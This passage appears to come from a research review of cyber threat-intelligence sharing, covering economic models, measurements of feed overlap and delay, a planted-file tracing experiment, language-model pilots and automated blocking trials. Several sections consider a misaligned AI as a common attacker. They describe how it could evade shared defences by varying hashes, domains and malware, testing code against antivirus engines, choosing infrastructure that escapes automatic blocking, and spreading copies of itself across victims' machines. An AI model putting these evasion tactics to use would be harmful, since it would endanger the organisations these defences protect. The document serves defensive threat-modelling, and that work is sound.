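Security vendors are good candidates for such a club because they all collect threat data. They exchange it, both automatically and in person, through a US nonprofit called the Cyber Threat Alliance. In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, the alliance's president, Daniel (2025), argues that vendors compete mainly on how they analyze data and act on it, so they give up little by sharing the raw data. In return, they see attacks they would have missed and sometimes receive warnings early enough to protect customers before the news is public. This is a pitch to prospective members,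 and Daniel concedes that sharing is hard work that takes resources from other activities. But the argument fits Gal-Or and Ghose's finding that competitors can gain from sharing.

Requiring members to contribute excludes organizations that have nothing to share, such as a small hospital with no security staff, although vendors that are members can still protect the hospital if it buys their products. The requirement also gives members a reason to meet their quota with worthless material.

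In *Beyond Free Riding* (2017), Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues proposed scoring contributions by quality to detect this. They defined four measures: whether an indicator is correctly labeled, whether it is relevant to other members, how useful its details are, and whether anyone has already submitted it. They tested the first three on labels that antivirus vendors had given to about 12,200 malware samples from 11 families. To score correctness, they trained a classifier on samples that analysts had checked by hand, then compared each vendor's labels with the classifier's. For relevance, they gave malware aimed at particular targets five times the weight of common malware that floods websites with traffic. For usefulness, they gave a specific family name 5 points, a generic label such as "trojan" 2, and an uninformative one such as "malware" 1.

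The ranking changed considerably. Some vendors with very high volume scored close to zero on quality, while others with high quality scores were rated 15% to 75% lower on volume alone. The vendors were not members of a sharing club with a quota, so the low scores don't show that anyone was free riding on purpose. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and different weights could produce a different ranking.

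The method's classifier can recognize only families that resemble those in its reference data. The first report of a new kind of attack could therefore earn a low score for correctness, even though it might be the most valuable report of the year. A club could revise scores once other members had confirmed the attack, but the contributor would have to wait for its reward.

### What a legal duty to report can repair

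Governments can also require victims to report. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, modeled two firms and a regulator that audits them at random. A firm that reports a breach bears a disclosure cost in paperwork and bad publicity. A firm that stays silent bears the same cost plus a fine if an audit finds the breach, and nothing extra if there is no audit. Reporting is therefore the better choice only if

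chance of an audit ≥ disclosure cost / (disclosure cost + fine)

Without audits, no fine is large enough to make firms disclose. If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so this would mean 40,000 audits per period. By the same formula, a fine nine times the disclosure cost would reduce the number of audits to 8,000.

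But higher fines also punish firms that didn't know they had been breached, because an audit can reveal an unreported breach but not whether the firm knew about it. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss 20% of breaches, which they consider optimistic. They find that enforced reporting reduces total costs only when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs little, firms miss few breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into advice. A stealthy AI would make firms miss more breaches, so fines would fall more often on firms that had hidden nothing. The model also leaves out time, though a report that satisfies the law may arrive too late to protect anyone.

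A reporting duty may also affect detection. In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) found that firms under such a duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, though the way the regulator enforces the duty can shift spending back toward prevention. The extra spending on detection could be useful for pooled detection because it raises p.

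### A misaligned AI as a common enemy

None of these models includes an attacker that threatens every member. Suppose a misaligned AI raises the value of a warning from 5 to 50, while the cost of sending it stays at 2. If the bank and the hospital both share, each gains 48, but either would gain 2 more by receiving warnings without sending any. The higher value makes reciprocity easier to sustain, because the chance of another round needs to be only 4% instead of 40%. However, a campaign that does enough damage in a few days may leave no later rounds in which to punish a silent member.

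A common enemy changes the bank's choice more directly if the bank's safety depends on the hospital's. The AI might run more copies of itself on the hospital's computers and use them to attack the bank. If the bank gets 5% of the hospital's benefit of 50, it gains 2.5 from a warning that costs 2, so it is better off sharing whatever the hospital does. At ordinary stakes, where the hospital's benefit is 5, the bank would need to get more than 40% of it.

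The higher stakes can affect the bank's decision only if the bank knows about them. The AI's first victims, whose warnings matter most, would probably mistake the attack for an ordinary intrusion and weigh the downsides of reporting it as they would for any other.

AI agents could reduce the labor of sharing by sorting logs, removing private details and writing up the warning. But if labor is half of the bank's cost of 2 in the original example, the bank is still better off by 1 staying silent even when agents do all of that work, because the legal and reputational costs remain. Agents would also make it easier to fill a club's quota with worthless indicators, so quality scoring would become more important.

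The remaining costs could be unusually high for a company whose own model is the misaligned AI. That company may be among the first to see evidence of the attack, in its own records. Warning others would mean admitting that its product was attacking other organizations, which could lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

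## Measurements of shared threat data

The economic models predict that victims will hold back warnings, but not how many warnings they will hold back. To study this, researchers collect the warnings that defenders share and measure how many there are, how late they arrive, and how often two sources report the same thing. This data doesn't include attacks that nobody reported, so researchers can only estimate indirectly what is missing. To trace a single warning from one company to the next, researchers have to plant one, as a 2026 experiment did with files.

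### How little the sources overlap

Lists of indicators from different threat-intelligence sources rarely look alike, which suggests that the sources observe different attacks. For Verizon's *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the security company Niddel combined six months of daily updates from 54 feeds of malicious internet addresses and domain names. More than 97% of the indicators appeared in only one feed. The feeds that overlapped mostly listed computers that scan the internet or send spam, perhaps because they drew on the same honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks). Feeds of servers that deliver and control malware had very little in common.

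Later comparisons gave similar results. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li and colleagues, 2019) found an average overlap of no more than 4.5%. Expensive sources also overlap little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors and found that, for 22 groups of attackers both claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators overlapped. The team's summary, *Commercial threat intelligence*, puts the overlap across all the vendors' data at 13% at most.

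The largest comparison concerns VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with up to 70 antivirus engines and is the security industry's main exchange for malware. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (Van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) compared its reports on 235 million files, from December 2020 to December 2021, with telemetry from tens of millions of Windows machines that ran one large vendor's antivirus software. Only 1.2% to 1.8% of the files flagged as malicious on VirusTotal also appeared in the telemetry, depending on how many engines had to agree that a file was malicious.

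The vendor had also detected 11.9 million malicious files that did not appear in that year's VirusTotal data. Van Liebergen and colleagues looked up a random million of these and found that nobody had ever submitted 89.1% of them. The vendor may have withheld files, as the economic models predict, or it may not always have had a copy to submit, since the telemetry contained only descriptions of files.

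Low overlap can be encouraging, because it means that each source records attacks the others miss and pooling them adds a lot of coverage. It can also mean that each source records so few attacks that even the pooled data misses most of them. Verizon explains the second reading with a method for counting fish. A biologist catches 100 fish, tags and releases them, and later makes a second catch. The tagged share of the second catch estimates the share of all the fish in the lake that the biologist tagged.

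If two vendors collect indicators independently and 4% of the first vendor's indicators also appear in the second's list, the second vendor has about 4% of all indicators. If the two lists are the same size, pooling them almost doubles coverage, to nearly 8%, but still misses about 92% of indicators. Defenders would need 17 independent sources of this size to cover half of all indicators and 57 to cover 90%.

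This calculation assumes that every indicator is equally likely to turn up in either list, which may be badly wrong. If one vendor's customers are all in Europe and the other's are all in America, their lists might hardly overlap even if each vendor saw nearly every attack in its own region. Coverage would then look worse than it is, and pooling would work very well. When feeds copy from the same honeypots, their overlap makes coverage look better than it is.

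Attackers may also use different addresses against different victims. Two vendors could then investigate the same group, learn the same techniques, and still collect different indicators. This plausibly explains part of the low overlap on the 22 groups, since both vendors knew enough to track them. If so, the vendors' coverage of attackers is better than the overlap suggests, but an indicator from one victim is less useful for protecting another.

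### A volunteer community with 4,000 members

During the pandemic, volunteers formed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share information about attacks that exploited the crisis, and gave away the resulting blocklist of malicious domain names. The coalition had over 4,000 members. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) call it the largest volunteer community of its kind they knew of. They tracked it to find out whether collaboration on this scale improves coverage and whether free data makes defenders better able to act.

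The coalition mostly aggregated threat data that the security industry already had. Members also submitted domains, but each domain had to pass an automated quality check based on VirusTotal before the coalition added it to the blocklist. The threshold was high, and members' submissions often failed.

The check kept false positives low, which matters for a list that recipients may apply without reviewing it. But it also changed the list's focus, so that only 1.4% to 3.6% of the listed domains were related to COVID-19. Most of the others were involved in generic abuse such as phishing, which defenders already had established ways to handle.

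The small COVID-related part of the blocklist overlapped least with existing abuse-detection systems, which already had only 25.1% of its domains when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% for the whole blocklist. Bouwman and colleagues regard this as promising evidence that such a community can contribute data that existing systems lack.

The coalition added few new COVID-19 domains in absolute terms. Between 140 and 360 of every 10,000 domains on the blocklist related to COVID-19, and roughly 100 to 270 of those were new to the existing systems. Across the whole list, about 4,160 of every 10,000 domains were new, so most of the coalition's additions concerned generic abuse. These figures measure only whether a domain was new, and a new entry helps only if somebody blocks it before an attack.

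The quality check would be a more serious problem in a campaign by a misaligned AI. A check that relies on antivirus engines favors domains already identified as malicious, so the first victim's report is the least likely to pass, because nobody else has seen the attack yet. The classifier that Al-Ibrahim and colleagues used to score contributions has a similar weakness. A community could put unconfirmed domains on a second list, which recipients would use to log traffic instead of blocking it. This would preserve early reports without letting one volunteer's mistake block a legitimate website, but someone would have to read the logs.

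### What the machine-readable warnings contain

STIX can record techniques as well as indicators. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, examined what people put in it. They found 84 services connected with STIX and collected data from the ten that openly published STIX data. The rest were offline, closed, paid, or used STIX without publishing STIX data, so the sample leaves out private exchanges such as those inside ISACs. From October 2014 to April 2023, the ten sources published 10.4 million objects, of which about 6.4 million were unique.

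Only 4.10% of the objects were duplicates across sources, which fits the low overlap in other feeds. Within a single source, however, 37.89% were duplicates, so a subscriber's software would often process the same warning more than once. Together, the ten sources published an average of 2,063 unique objects a day. The testing institute AV-TEST registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily, and Jin and colleagues conclude the volume of shared data is too low. The comparison is rough because blocking one domain can stop many files.

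Nearly all of the material came from the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain. Indicators, mostly file hashes and web addresses, made up 99% of the objects in the older version of STIX and 95% in the newer one. Of about 2.5 million objects in the newer version, 1,662 described techniques. Only 0.09% of the indicators in the older version came with a rule that security software could use to detect the attack.

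Sources also rarely used features that would help recipients decide how to act on a warning. Organizations rarely confirmed one another's indicators, with only 1,273 such "sightings" in the newer data. Fewer than 2% of the newer indicators had an expiry date, although attackers often abandon addresses quickly.

Jin and colleagues checked the accuracy of recent indicators by looking them up on VirusTotal. At least one engine flagged 97% of the URLs, but only 51% of the IP addresses and 40% of the domain names. The rest could be mistakes or malicious sites that the engines missed, so a recipient that blocked them automatically would take a considerable risk. In addition, 19% of the objects that should have named a group of attackers named a piece of malware or a technique instead.

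Detection rules should hold up better than hashes, since one rule can match many variants of a program. YARA is the most widely used language for writing rules that look for patterns in files. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million YARA rules, many of them copies, from 1,853 public code repositories on GitHub. Rules by ten authors accounted for 80% of adoption, meaning reuse in other people's repositories. ThreatFox, the indicator platform with the credit system, also depended on a small minority of its users.

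The repositories were also out of date. The median repository had been inactive for 782 days, and the median delay between a rule's first appearance and its adoption elsewhere was 4.2 years. In tests on 4,026 malicious and 2,000 harmless files, the rules missed much of the malware and raised many false alarms, even though they averaged 99.4 out of 100 on a tool that checks how well rules are written.

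Coverage was best for older threats, especially ransomware. There were far fewer rules for loaders, which bring other malware into a network, and stealers, which collect passwords. Those programs appear early in an intrusion, when detection would be most useful.

Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues included personal and experimental projects, and some of the repositories they studied are probably old copies that nobody relies on. A defender who follows the ten most influential authors directly could get rules much sooner than the 4.2-year figure suggests. But pooled detection would then depend on a few people noticing a new attack and having time to write about it.

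### How late the warnings arrive

Some shared data arrives quickly. For new malicious files that appeared both in the vendor's telemetry and on VirusTotal, van Liebergen and colleagues found a median delay of 4.4 hours between a customer's machine first encountering a file and its submission to VirusTotal. In 39% of cases, VirusTotal had the file first. But the mean delay was 21 days, because 12% of the files took at least three months to arrive.

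The delay measured here starts when a file reaches a customer, perhaps long before anyone recognizes it as malicious, and ends when VirusTotal receives it, so it differs from time to protection. The engines may not flag the file when it arrives. About 600,000 files, or 0.3% of the new ones, passed every engine on their first scan, though at least four engines later flagged them. Half of these files took more than a week to be flagged by four engines. The measurement also excludes the many files that nobody submitted.

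Jin and colleagues found that the STIX sources published 72% of web addresses on the same day as VirusTotal or earlier, but were much slower with file hashes. For example, only two of the ten sources ever included the first known samples of Mirai, malware that took over internet-connected devices, and the ransomware WannaCry. These two sources published the Mirai sample 43 and 55 days after it was first submitted to VirusTotal, and the WannaCry sample 96 and 109 days after. They were faster with later variants, taking 10 to 50 days on average. Both attacks were front-page news, so most defenders had heard of them long before, but software that relied on these feeds would not have had the hashes.

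Defenders also want to know which addresses are exploiting a newly published vulnerability. Kodituwakku and colleagues tracked six critical vulnerabilities from 2023 through the feeds of 16 providers. The first indicators appeared between two and 30 days after a vulnerability was published. Often a burst of indicators followed, then a trickle that lasted weeks.

The 30-day case was MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending large files. Its vulnerability entry appeared on June 3, 2023, but mass exploitation had begun on May 27, according to Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*. The first addresses linked to the attacks therefore reached these 16 feeds more than five weeks after the attacks started. Of the 149 addresses that the feeds listed, 44% came in the first batch and nearly all the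 rest within the next five days. Some may have been in the feeds earlier without a link to MOVEit, in which case subscribers could already have blocked them.

People often discuss attacks on social media before threat feeds list them. *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that reads posts on X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord, groups posts that seem to concern the same campaign, and investigates each group. Other agents check the evidence before the system publishes a report. In 31 days the system produced 8,288 reports. Six public feeds each lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the system's indicators. The system also found evidence that attackers were exploiting vulnerabilities up to 13.4 days before CISA added them to the KEV catalog.

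The 13.4 days is the best case, and CISA adds a vulnerability only once it has evidence of exploitation. The missing indicators could again mean either that the system finds attacks the feeds miss or that it accepts weak evidence the feeds would reject. Still, the result suggests that part of the delay comes from collecting and checking reports, which AI agents can speed up, though not when a victim says nothing in public.

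Emeksiz and colleagues' own results seem much more encouraging. They searched public sources for signals related to 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024. Two kinds of source, vendors' research and one other, together covered 92.6% of the attacks.

That figure doesn't measure the chance of a warning, because the sample included only attacks that had at least one public signal by the day they happened. Coverage also counted signals that appeared after the attack. Some of the early signals were quite general. For instance, a leak about the criminal group Conti counted as a signal for the group's attack on Costa Rica 51 days later.

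The study is more useful for deciding which sources to read, because it also has 12 control cases, mostly serious vulnerabilities, that did not lead to a publicly reported attack within 180 days. The National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to CVE entries, had signals for 11 of the 12 controls but only 11 of the 54 attacks, so an entry there is weak evidence that an attack is coming. Alerts from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, covered 15 attacks and none of the controls. With only 12 controls, the alerts' true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%.

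### How much of one attack recurs in the next

A quick warning is useful only if later attacks resemble the one it describes. Several of these studies measure how often attackers reuse the same address, program or vulnerability. That rate limits the share of later attacks that a warning could stop, but none of the studies measures that share directly.

Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi (2005), in *Collaborating Against Common Enemies*, studied attacking IP addresses in one to three months of logs from 1,700 intrusion detection systems in the United States and Europe. About 20% of the addresses attacked more than one network, and these accounted for 40% of all alerts. They attacked the next network within 10 minutes more than 75% of the time, so a daily list of bad addresses would usually have been far too slow to warn it.

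The attackers that a network had in common with others appeared mainly at four to six other networks, and these groups stayed the same throughout the study. The networks in a group seemed to run similar software but did not have neighboring internet addresses. In the logs with enough detail, most groups mainly faced one type of attack, such as attacks on mail servers.

In a simulation, a network that exchanged alerts only with its own group detected 95% of the attackers it would have found by exchanging alerts with all 1,700 networks, while generating less than 0.3% of the traffic. Exchanging alerts with the same number of randomly chosen networks hardly helped. This is encouraging for pooled detection, because a group of six can build trust much more easily than a group of 1,700. But an ISAC brings together organizations from one industry, and they may run quite different software. Verizon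 also found that parts of different industries often faced more similar incidents than parts of the same industry, and suggested that organizing sharing by industry might be counterproductive.

Verizon's report also measures how quickly attacks spread, using 2014 data from customers of a company called RiskAnalytics. Three-quarters of attacks spread from the first victim to the second within 24 hours, and over 40% did so in less than an hour. Most of the addresses involved stayed on the company's lists for less than a day. Verizon notes that the data mostly reflects high-volume, opportunistic attacks and may not apply to slow, targeted ones, which a misaligned AI could also carry out.

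How much malware organizations have in common depends on whether defenders compare file hashes or malware families. Verizon analyzed about 170 million malware detections at nearly 10,000 organizations in 2014 and found that 70% to 90% of samples were unique to a single organization, so a hash from one victim could match at most the remaining 10% to 30% of samples elsewhere. But these samples were unique only by hash. Criminals used software to make small changes to the same programs, and 20 malware families accounted for about 70% of the activity.

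The VirusTotal study found that in 2021 the engines' labels were enough to assign 62% of new files to a family on the first scan, usually because the files were variants of malware the engines could already identify. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring transfer from older malware to new. However, the figure counts files, so a family with millions of variants weighs far more than one careful intrusion. Some of the files were also just unwanted software, such as programs that show advertisements.

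Attackers reused vulnerabilities most of all. For Verizon's report, Risk I/O examined more than 200 million successful exploitations at over 20,000 organizations. Ten vulnerabilities accounted for almost 97% of the exploitation in 2014. Fixing those ten would have prevented nearly all of it, whatever addresses and malware the attackers used. But Risk I/O searched for signs of vulnerabilities that already had CVE numbers, so the total excludes attacks through unreported flaws.

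All of these figures describe human attackers, most of whom had little reason to change a tool that still worked. An AI that deliberately varied its tools would lower them by different amounts:

- **File hashes** have little transfer left to lose. Human criminals already change them automatically, and an AI could bring the 10% to 30% close to zero.
- **Addresses** would lose most of their value if the AI used a new one for each victim. It would have to rent or hack enough machines, which takes effort and could itself attract attention.
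- **Malware families** could see the largest fall. Antivirus engines recognize a new file because it resembles an older one, and an AI could write each program from scratch. It could also test its programs against antivirus engines before using them, as human malware developers do with VirusTotal. If transfer fell from 62% to 6%, sharing would stop about a tenth as many attacks, since the formula for the race multiplies by transfer.
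- **Vulnerabilities** would still be the hardest to vary, although an AI that was very good at finding unreported flaws could do it, at least against its most valuable targets.

Techniques may still transfer well if copies of one model behave alike. To find out, defenders would have to share descriptions of techniques. Such descriptions made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the objects that Jin and colleagues collected in the newer version of STIX.

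## Experiments on sharing and its automation

Collections of shared data can't show where missing warnings stopped. To find out, Galloway, Chang and colleagues sent traceable files to 30 security vendors and recorded where the traces appeared, in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026). These antivirus companies, sandbox services and threat-intelligence platforms collect files and indicators from many sources and pass them on. Other researchers and a US laboratory have tested whether machines can take over writing, sending and acting on warnings.

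### Following a planted file

The planted file was harmless but looked suspicious, partly because it contained a disabled keylogger (a program that records what someone types). Each time the file ran, it contacted a unique web address containing an identifier for the original submission, a random code for that run, and a fingerprint of the machine. It also left behind a second file, which would contact an address that included the history of the first. If one vendor ran the original and another later ran the second file, the researchers' server recorded both in order. The researchers could also distinguish machines that ran the file from those that only looked up the address, so they knew whether a vendor had passed on the file itself or just an indicator.

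Vendors analyzed 20 of the 30 files, mostly starting within 30 minutes. Only five vendors shared what they extracted, and only two helped get a malicious domain taken down. Antivirus companies generally received more than they shared. Sandbox services rarely passed anything on, but they published their reports on the submitted files, so other defenders could have looked them up.

Each vendor that did share passed on fewer than half of the indicators it produced, and domain names were shared much more often than files. A recipient can block one server with just a domain name, but usually needs the file to write a rule that detects the malware's behavior.

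Much of the sharing went through four vendors that collect material from others, add their own analysis and redistribute it. Galloway and colleagues call these "nexus" vendors. The planted files ran 1,033 times in the first round of the experiment, and 742 of those runs followed submissions to two threat-intelligence platforms. A file that reached a well-connected vendor could spread widely, while most of the others stopped where they were submitted. Depending on so few vendors makes the system fragile, but it also makes the system easier to improve, much as filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers did in the worm simulations. Persuading a few central vendors to share faster could help more than recruiting many small ones.

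Extracting an indicator took seconds, but sharing it often took hours or days. One antivirus company waited about two days before passing material to a nexus vendor, and the handoff set off a burst of analysis elsewhere. About half of all runs took place more than three days after submission. According to Galloway and colleagues, such delays lengthened the time before someone blocked or suspended a domain by up to 20%. They note that a vendor can benefit from delay because its customers have the data to themselves for longer, which is the kind of private incentive that the economic models describe.

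Information that did spread almost always led to action against the attacker's infrastructure. The team used nine domains in three rounds, and someone blocked or suspended every one. Blocking often took less than a day, and sometimes about an hour, but it protected only users of a particular filter or blocklist. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, took 8 to 11 days to suspend a domain for everyone. For four of the nine domains, this suspension was the only action the team recorded.

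This result probably overstates how well the system would handle an AI that used a new domain for each victim. In each round, all the files sent to one type of vendor used the same domain, so if a single vendor shared it, that could trigger action covering all of those files. Vendors also often failed to connect a malicious file with its server. On average, 27.5 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the planted file, but only about three flagged the web address it contacted and about one flagged the domain.

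In later rounds, the team wrapped the file in an extra layer to hide it. Vendors ran it 35% less often, although slightly more antivirus engines called it malicious. When the team wrapped a popular, harmless compression program in the same way, 31 to 40 of 72 engines flagged it, which suggests that many engines were reacting to the wrapping. Real attackers also write malware that stays inactive when it recognizes a vendor's sandbox. The team estimated that this tactic could cut the number of vendors receiving the extracted information by 25%.

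The experiment covered only free services. Paid services usually analyze files privately and may behave differently. The experiment also began with a file that someone had already found and submitted. An AI's first victims would have to notice its malware and be willing to upload it, and the malware would probably be less conspicuous than a file designed to attract attention.

### Language models as threat analysts

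Before a victim can send a useful warning, someone has to extract the indicators, describe the techniques, remove private details and encode the result. Vasan and colleagues tested whether language models could do these four jobs. Few of the 18 practitioners they surveyed already used such models, but many wanted AI to help. Fifteen chose filtering noisy logs as a good use for it, and 14 chose finding and removing private information. However, 16 questioned whether AI could filter raw logs reliably, and 13 expected it to introduce errors into shared data.

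The use of AI agents may be more common in threat intelligence as a whole. *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey by the security company Flashpoint in which almost half of the organizations were using or piloting agents for this work. Security leaders seemed reluctant to let the agents act without restriction.

For the pilot studies, Vasan and colleagues ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox. They also replayed five real intrusions in a small test network, following published incident reports step by step. Two analysts labeled the correct answers independently and settled their disagreements afterward. The team set aside some of the material to tune the instructions, then tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on 45 malware reports and four intrusions. GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, which organizations can run on their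 own computers. Each model processed every input three times, and an answer counted only if it appeared at least twice.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators found, of 1,472 | 365 | 363 | 461 |
| False indicators | 105 | 145 | 451 |
| Techniques found, of 254 | 227 | 201 | 186 |
| False techniques | 161 | 102 | 74 |
| Private details removed with privacy first, of 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 |
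| Other details removed with privacy first | 1 | 50 | 11 |
| Private details removed with usefulness first, of 92 | 84 | 82 | 89 |
| Other details removed with usefulness first | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| Correct STIX links, of 38 | 34 | 38 | 38 |
| False STIX links | 14 | 29 | 35 |

In the first pilot, the models had to pick out the traces of malware from thousands of recorded events. Between 51% and 78% of the indicators they reported were correct, compared with 41% for a simple rule that reported everything the malware had created or modified. But the rule found every labeled indicator, while the models found only 25% to 31%. The models tended to choose things that looked malicious and miss ordinary-looking ones, such as a changed file in a legitimate program's folder. The low percentages may overstate the practical loss, because many of the labeled indicators were nearly identical file paths that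 came from a single behavior.

The models did better at naming techniques. All three had an F1 score of 0.71 or 0.72, where 1 means no missed or false answers. Sigma, an open library of detection rules, scored 0.16. Models could help with the shortage of techniques in shared data by suggesting descriptions directly from the evidence. An analyst would still have to check these descriptions, because the models listed techniques that the evidence did not support. All three models also missed masquerading, in which malware poses as something legitimate, although it occurred in 21 of the reports.

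To test the removal of private details, the team added names, email addresses, machine names and other details of an invented victim to published incident reports. The models had to remove these but keep similar-looking details about the attacker. When told to put privacy first, Claude Opus 4.8 removed all 92 scored details and only one detail it should have kept. GPT-5.5 missed one but removed 50 details that identified nobody. When told to put the report's usefulness first, the models left three to 10 private details in place. They also left in most of the 10 phrases that revealed the victim's industry, size or region.

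Vasan and colleagues conclude that organizations need explicit policies for handling details that are both private and useful. The near-perfect privacy score suggests that models may be close to automating cautious redaction, although the test covered only four reports. The scoring also counts every unnecessary removal equally, whether the model deleted a stock phrase or the address of the attacker's server.

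In the last pilot, the models encoded an analyst's findings in STIX. Standard software could read every file, and each file contained all the indicators and techniques supplied. The models correctly classified 19 of 21 programs as malware or as legitimate tools the attacker had misused. Most of the errors were in the links between objects. GLM 5.2, for example, made all 38 correct links but also added 35 false ones, such as connecting a file's hash to the wrong program.

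Vasan and colleagues therefore want an analyst to review each step. A benign file on a shared blocklist can cause false alarms at every organization that uses the list, and a false link in a STIX file passes all format checks. Vasan and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to their task design, in which a model reads a whole report and answers in one pass. They expect better results from agents that divide the evidence into parts, propose answers and check each answer against the events that support it.

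The tests were also cheap, with all the final runs costing about $207 for Claude Opus 4.8, $84 for GPT-5.5 and $75 for GLM 5.2 at list prices. With an open-weight model, an organization also does not have to send an unredacted incident report to an outside company to have it redacted.

No one appears to have published a rerun of these pilots with stronger models, and results on related tasks are mixed. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on reading threat reports, querying data and writing detection rules, which is the work of a recipient rather than a sender. Microsoft later found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved substantially on this benchmark. In the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (April 2026), where models must hunt for attacks without being told where to look, the best model passed in five of 13 categories of attacker behavior,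 though newer models may do better.

The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) concludes that results on structured knowledge tests are not reliable evidence of performance in an operational threat-intelligence team.

### Trials at banks and state governments

Sending indicators and acting on them requires less judgment than writing a full report, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has automated both in working organizations. *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) describes APL's first trial, which ran from April to September 2018 with three financial institutions and FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing center.

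Members emailed indicators to the center, where software scored them and published them in STIX. A score of 0 meant the indicator was on a list of known safe items, 1 meant its status was undetermined, 2 meant one other source supported it, and 3 meant several did. At each institution, software then checked the indicator against local lists, looked up its reputation and searched the past 30 days of logs for contact with it. Typically, an analyst reviewed the resulting ticket and approved a response, which the software carried out.

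| Step | Manual process | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Score and publish the indicator | 5 hours 49 minutes | 1 minute |
| Begin the response | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Complete the response and close the ticket | 10 minutes | 3 hours 3 minutes |
| Total | 9 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

Automation saved almost seven hours, but the last step became much slower because software can queue decisions much faster than people can make them. Each indicator now waited about three hours for a person to approve and close it, which was 98% of the total time.

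In the trial, the automated feed contained only 1,645 of the 5,275 entries (31%) on the center's ordinary portal. About two-thirds of the matches between the two feeds were internet addresses, which an attacker can change easily.

The second trial, in 2020, involved Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas, Arizona's Maricopa County and MS-ISAC, the sharing center for state and local governments. Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that the time needed to defend a network fell from about three days to less than three minutes. StateScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states' response times to minutes* reports that an agency often took about three minutes to go from detection to response with full automation, compared with about eight hours when a person had to approve the response.

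One state received a warning early enough to block 270,000 attacks on the day the source first appeared, and about half a million over several days. This is direct evidence of pooled detection operating on live networks, which none of the studies of shared data provides. But some of the blocked attacks may have been routine attempts that other defenses would have stopped, so the count does not show how many would have succeeded. The laboratory was also reporting on its own system, and the published results include no comparison with a similar state that did not receive the feed.

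### How low-regret blocking works

To make automatic blocking safer, APL separated whether an indicator is malicious from whether blocking it would do harm, two questions that analysts usually answer together. An indicator is "low-regret" if blocking it is very unlikely to disrupt operations, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Frick relays a colleague's summary, "it's OK to be wrong as long as you're not sorry," in Route Fifty's *States testing automated, shared threat intelligence cut response time to minutes* (2020).

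The sharing center applies the first set of rules, which Frick (2021) describes in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage*. Software first looks for some sign of malicious activity, such as an alert from a sensor. It then removes anything on a list of services that members depend on, such as search engines. Next it looks for features that malicious indicators often have and important services usually lack. For instance, APL's workflow treated any domain less than 30 days old as low-regret, because a recently registered domain is unlikely to be essential to anyone. An internet address connected with only one or two domains is also safer to block than one that hosts hundreds of websites. In APL's trials, about a third of the incoming intelligence passed such tests within seconds.

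The center sends out low-regret indicators at once, without waiting for proof, because attackers abandon many indicators before an analyst can confirm them. It keeps the rest for its analysts, who can release an indicator later if they confirm the threat.

*Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) describes the checks that each recipient then runs on its own network. The most useful check is whether anyone in the organization has ever contacted the address or used the file, because if nobody has, blocking it is unlikely to interrupt anyone's work. In earlier trials, up to 99% of indicators that were not false positives passed this check. A recipient can clear many more indicators for blocking than the center can, because it has to consider only its own network and the center has to consider all its members. The software also records each block so that staff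 can reverse it if they later need the service.

These rules work best against disposable infrastructure. If an AI registered a new domain for its campaign, recipients could block it within minutes and lose nothing. But that would not help if the AI used a different domain for each victim. And if it worked through hacked websites or cloud services that its targets already used, its indicators would be high-regret and would go to an analyst, who might take hours. An AI that understood the rules could choose that kind of infrastructure.

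*Deploying Indicators of Compromise (IOCs) for Network Defense* (Watson, 2021) concludes from four years of trials that shared indicators help most when attackers reuse them against several organizations and security products don't yet block them. But organizations most often share indicators from late in an attack, such as the address of a control server. These are easier for defenders to find, but they are also the easiest for attackers to change. An indicator from the initial break-in could prevent other infections, but many organizations don't keep the records needed to trace an attack back that far.

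The trials did not lead to widespread automatic blocking. MS-ISAC planned to offer the system to its more than 10,000 members in early 2021, but StateScoop noted that mostly larger organizations had the software to use it. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Real-Time Indicator Feeds*, most members can connect to its current feeds, which support automatic blocking, without extra equipment. Yet by 2025 only a handful of members acted on threat intelligence without a human step, as the first section described. CISA, which funded the state trial, now keeps its low-regret white paper in an archive of material that may be out of date.

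### Where people still set the pace

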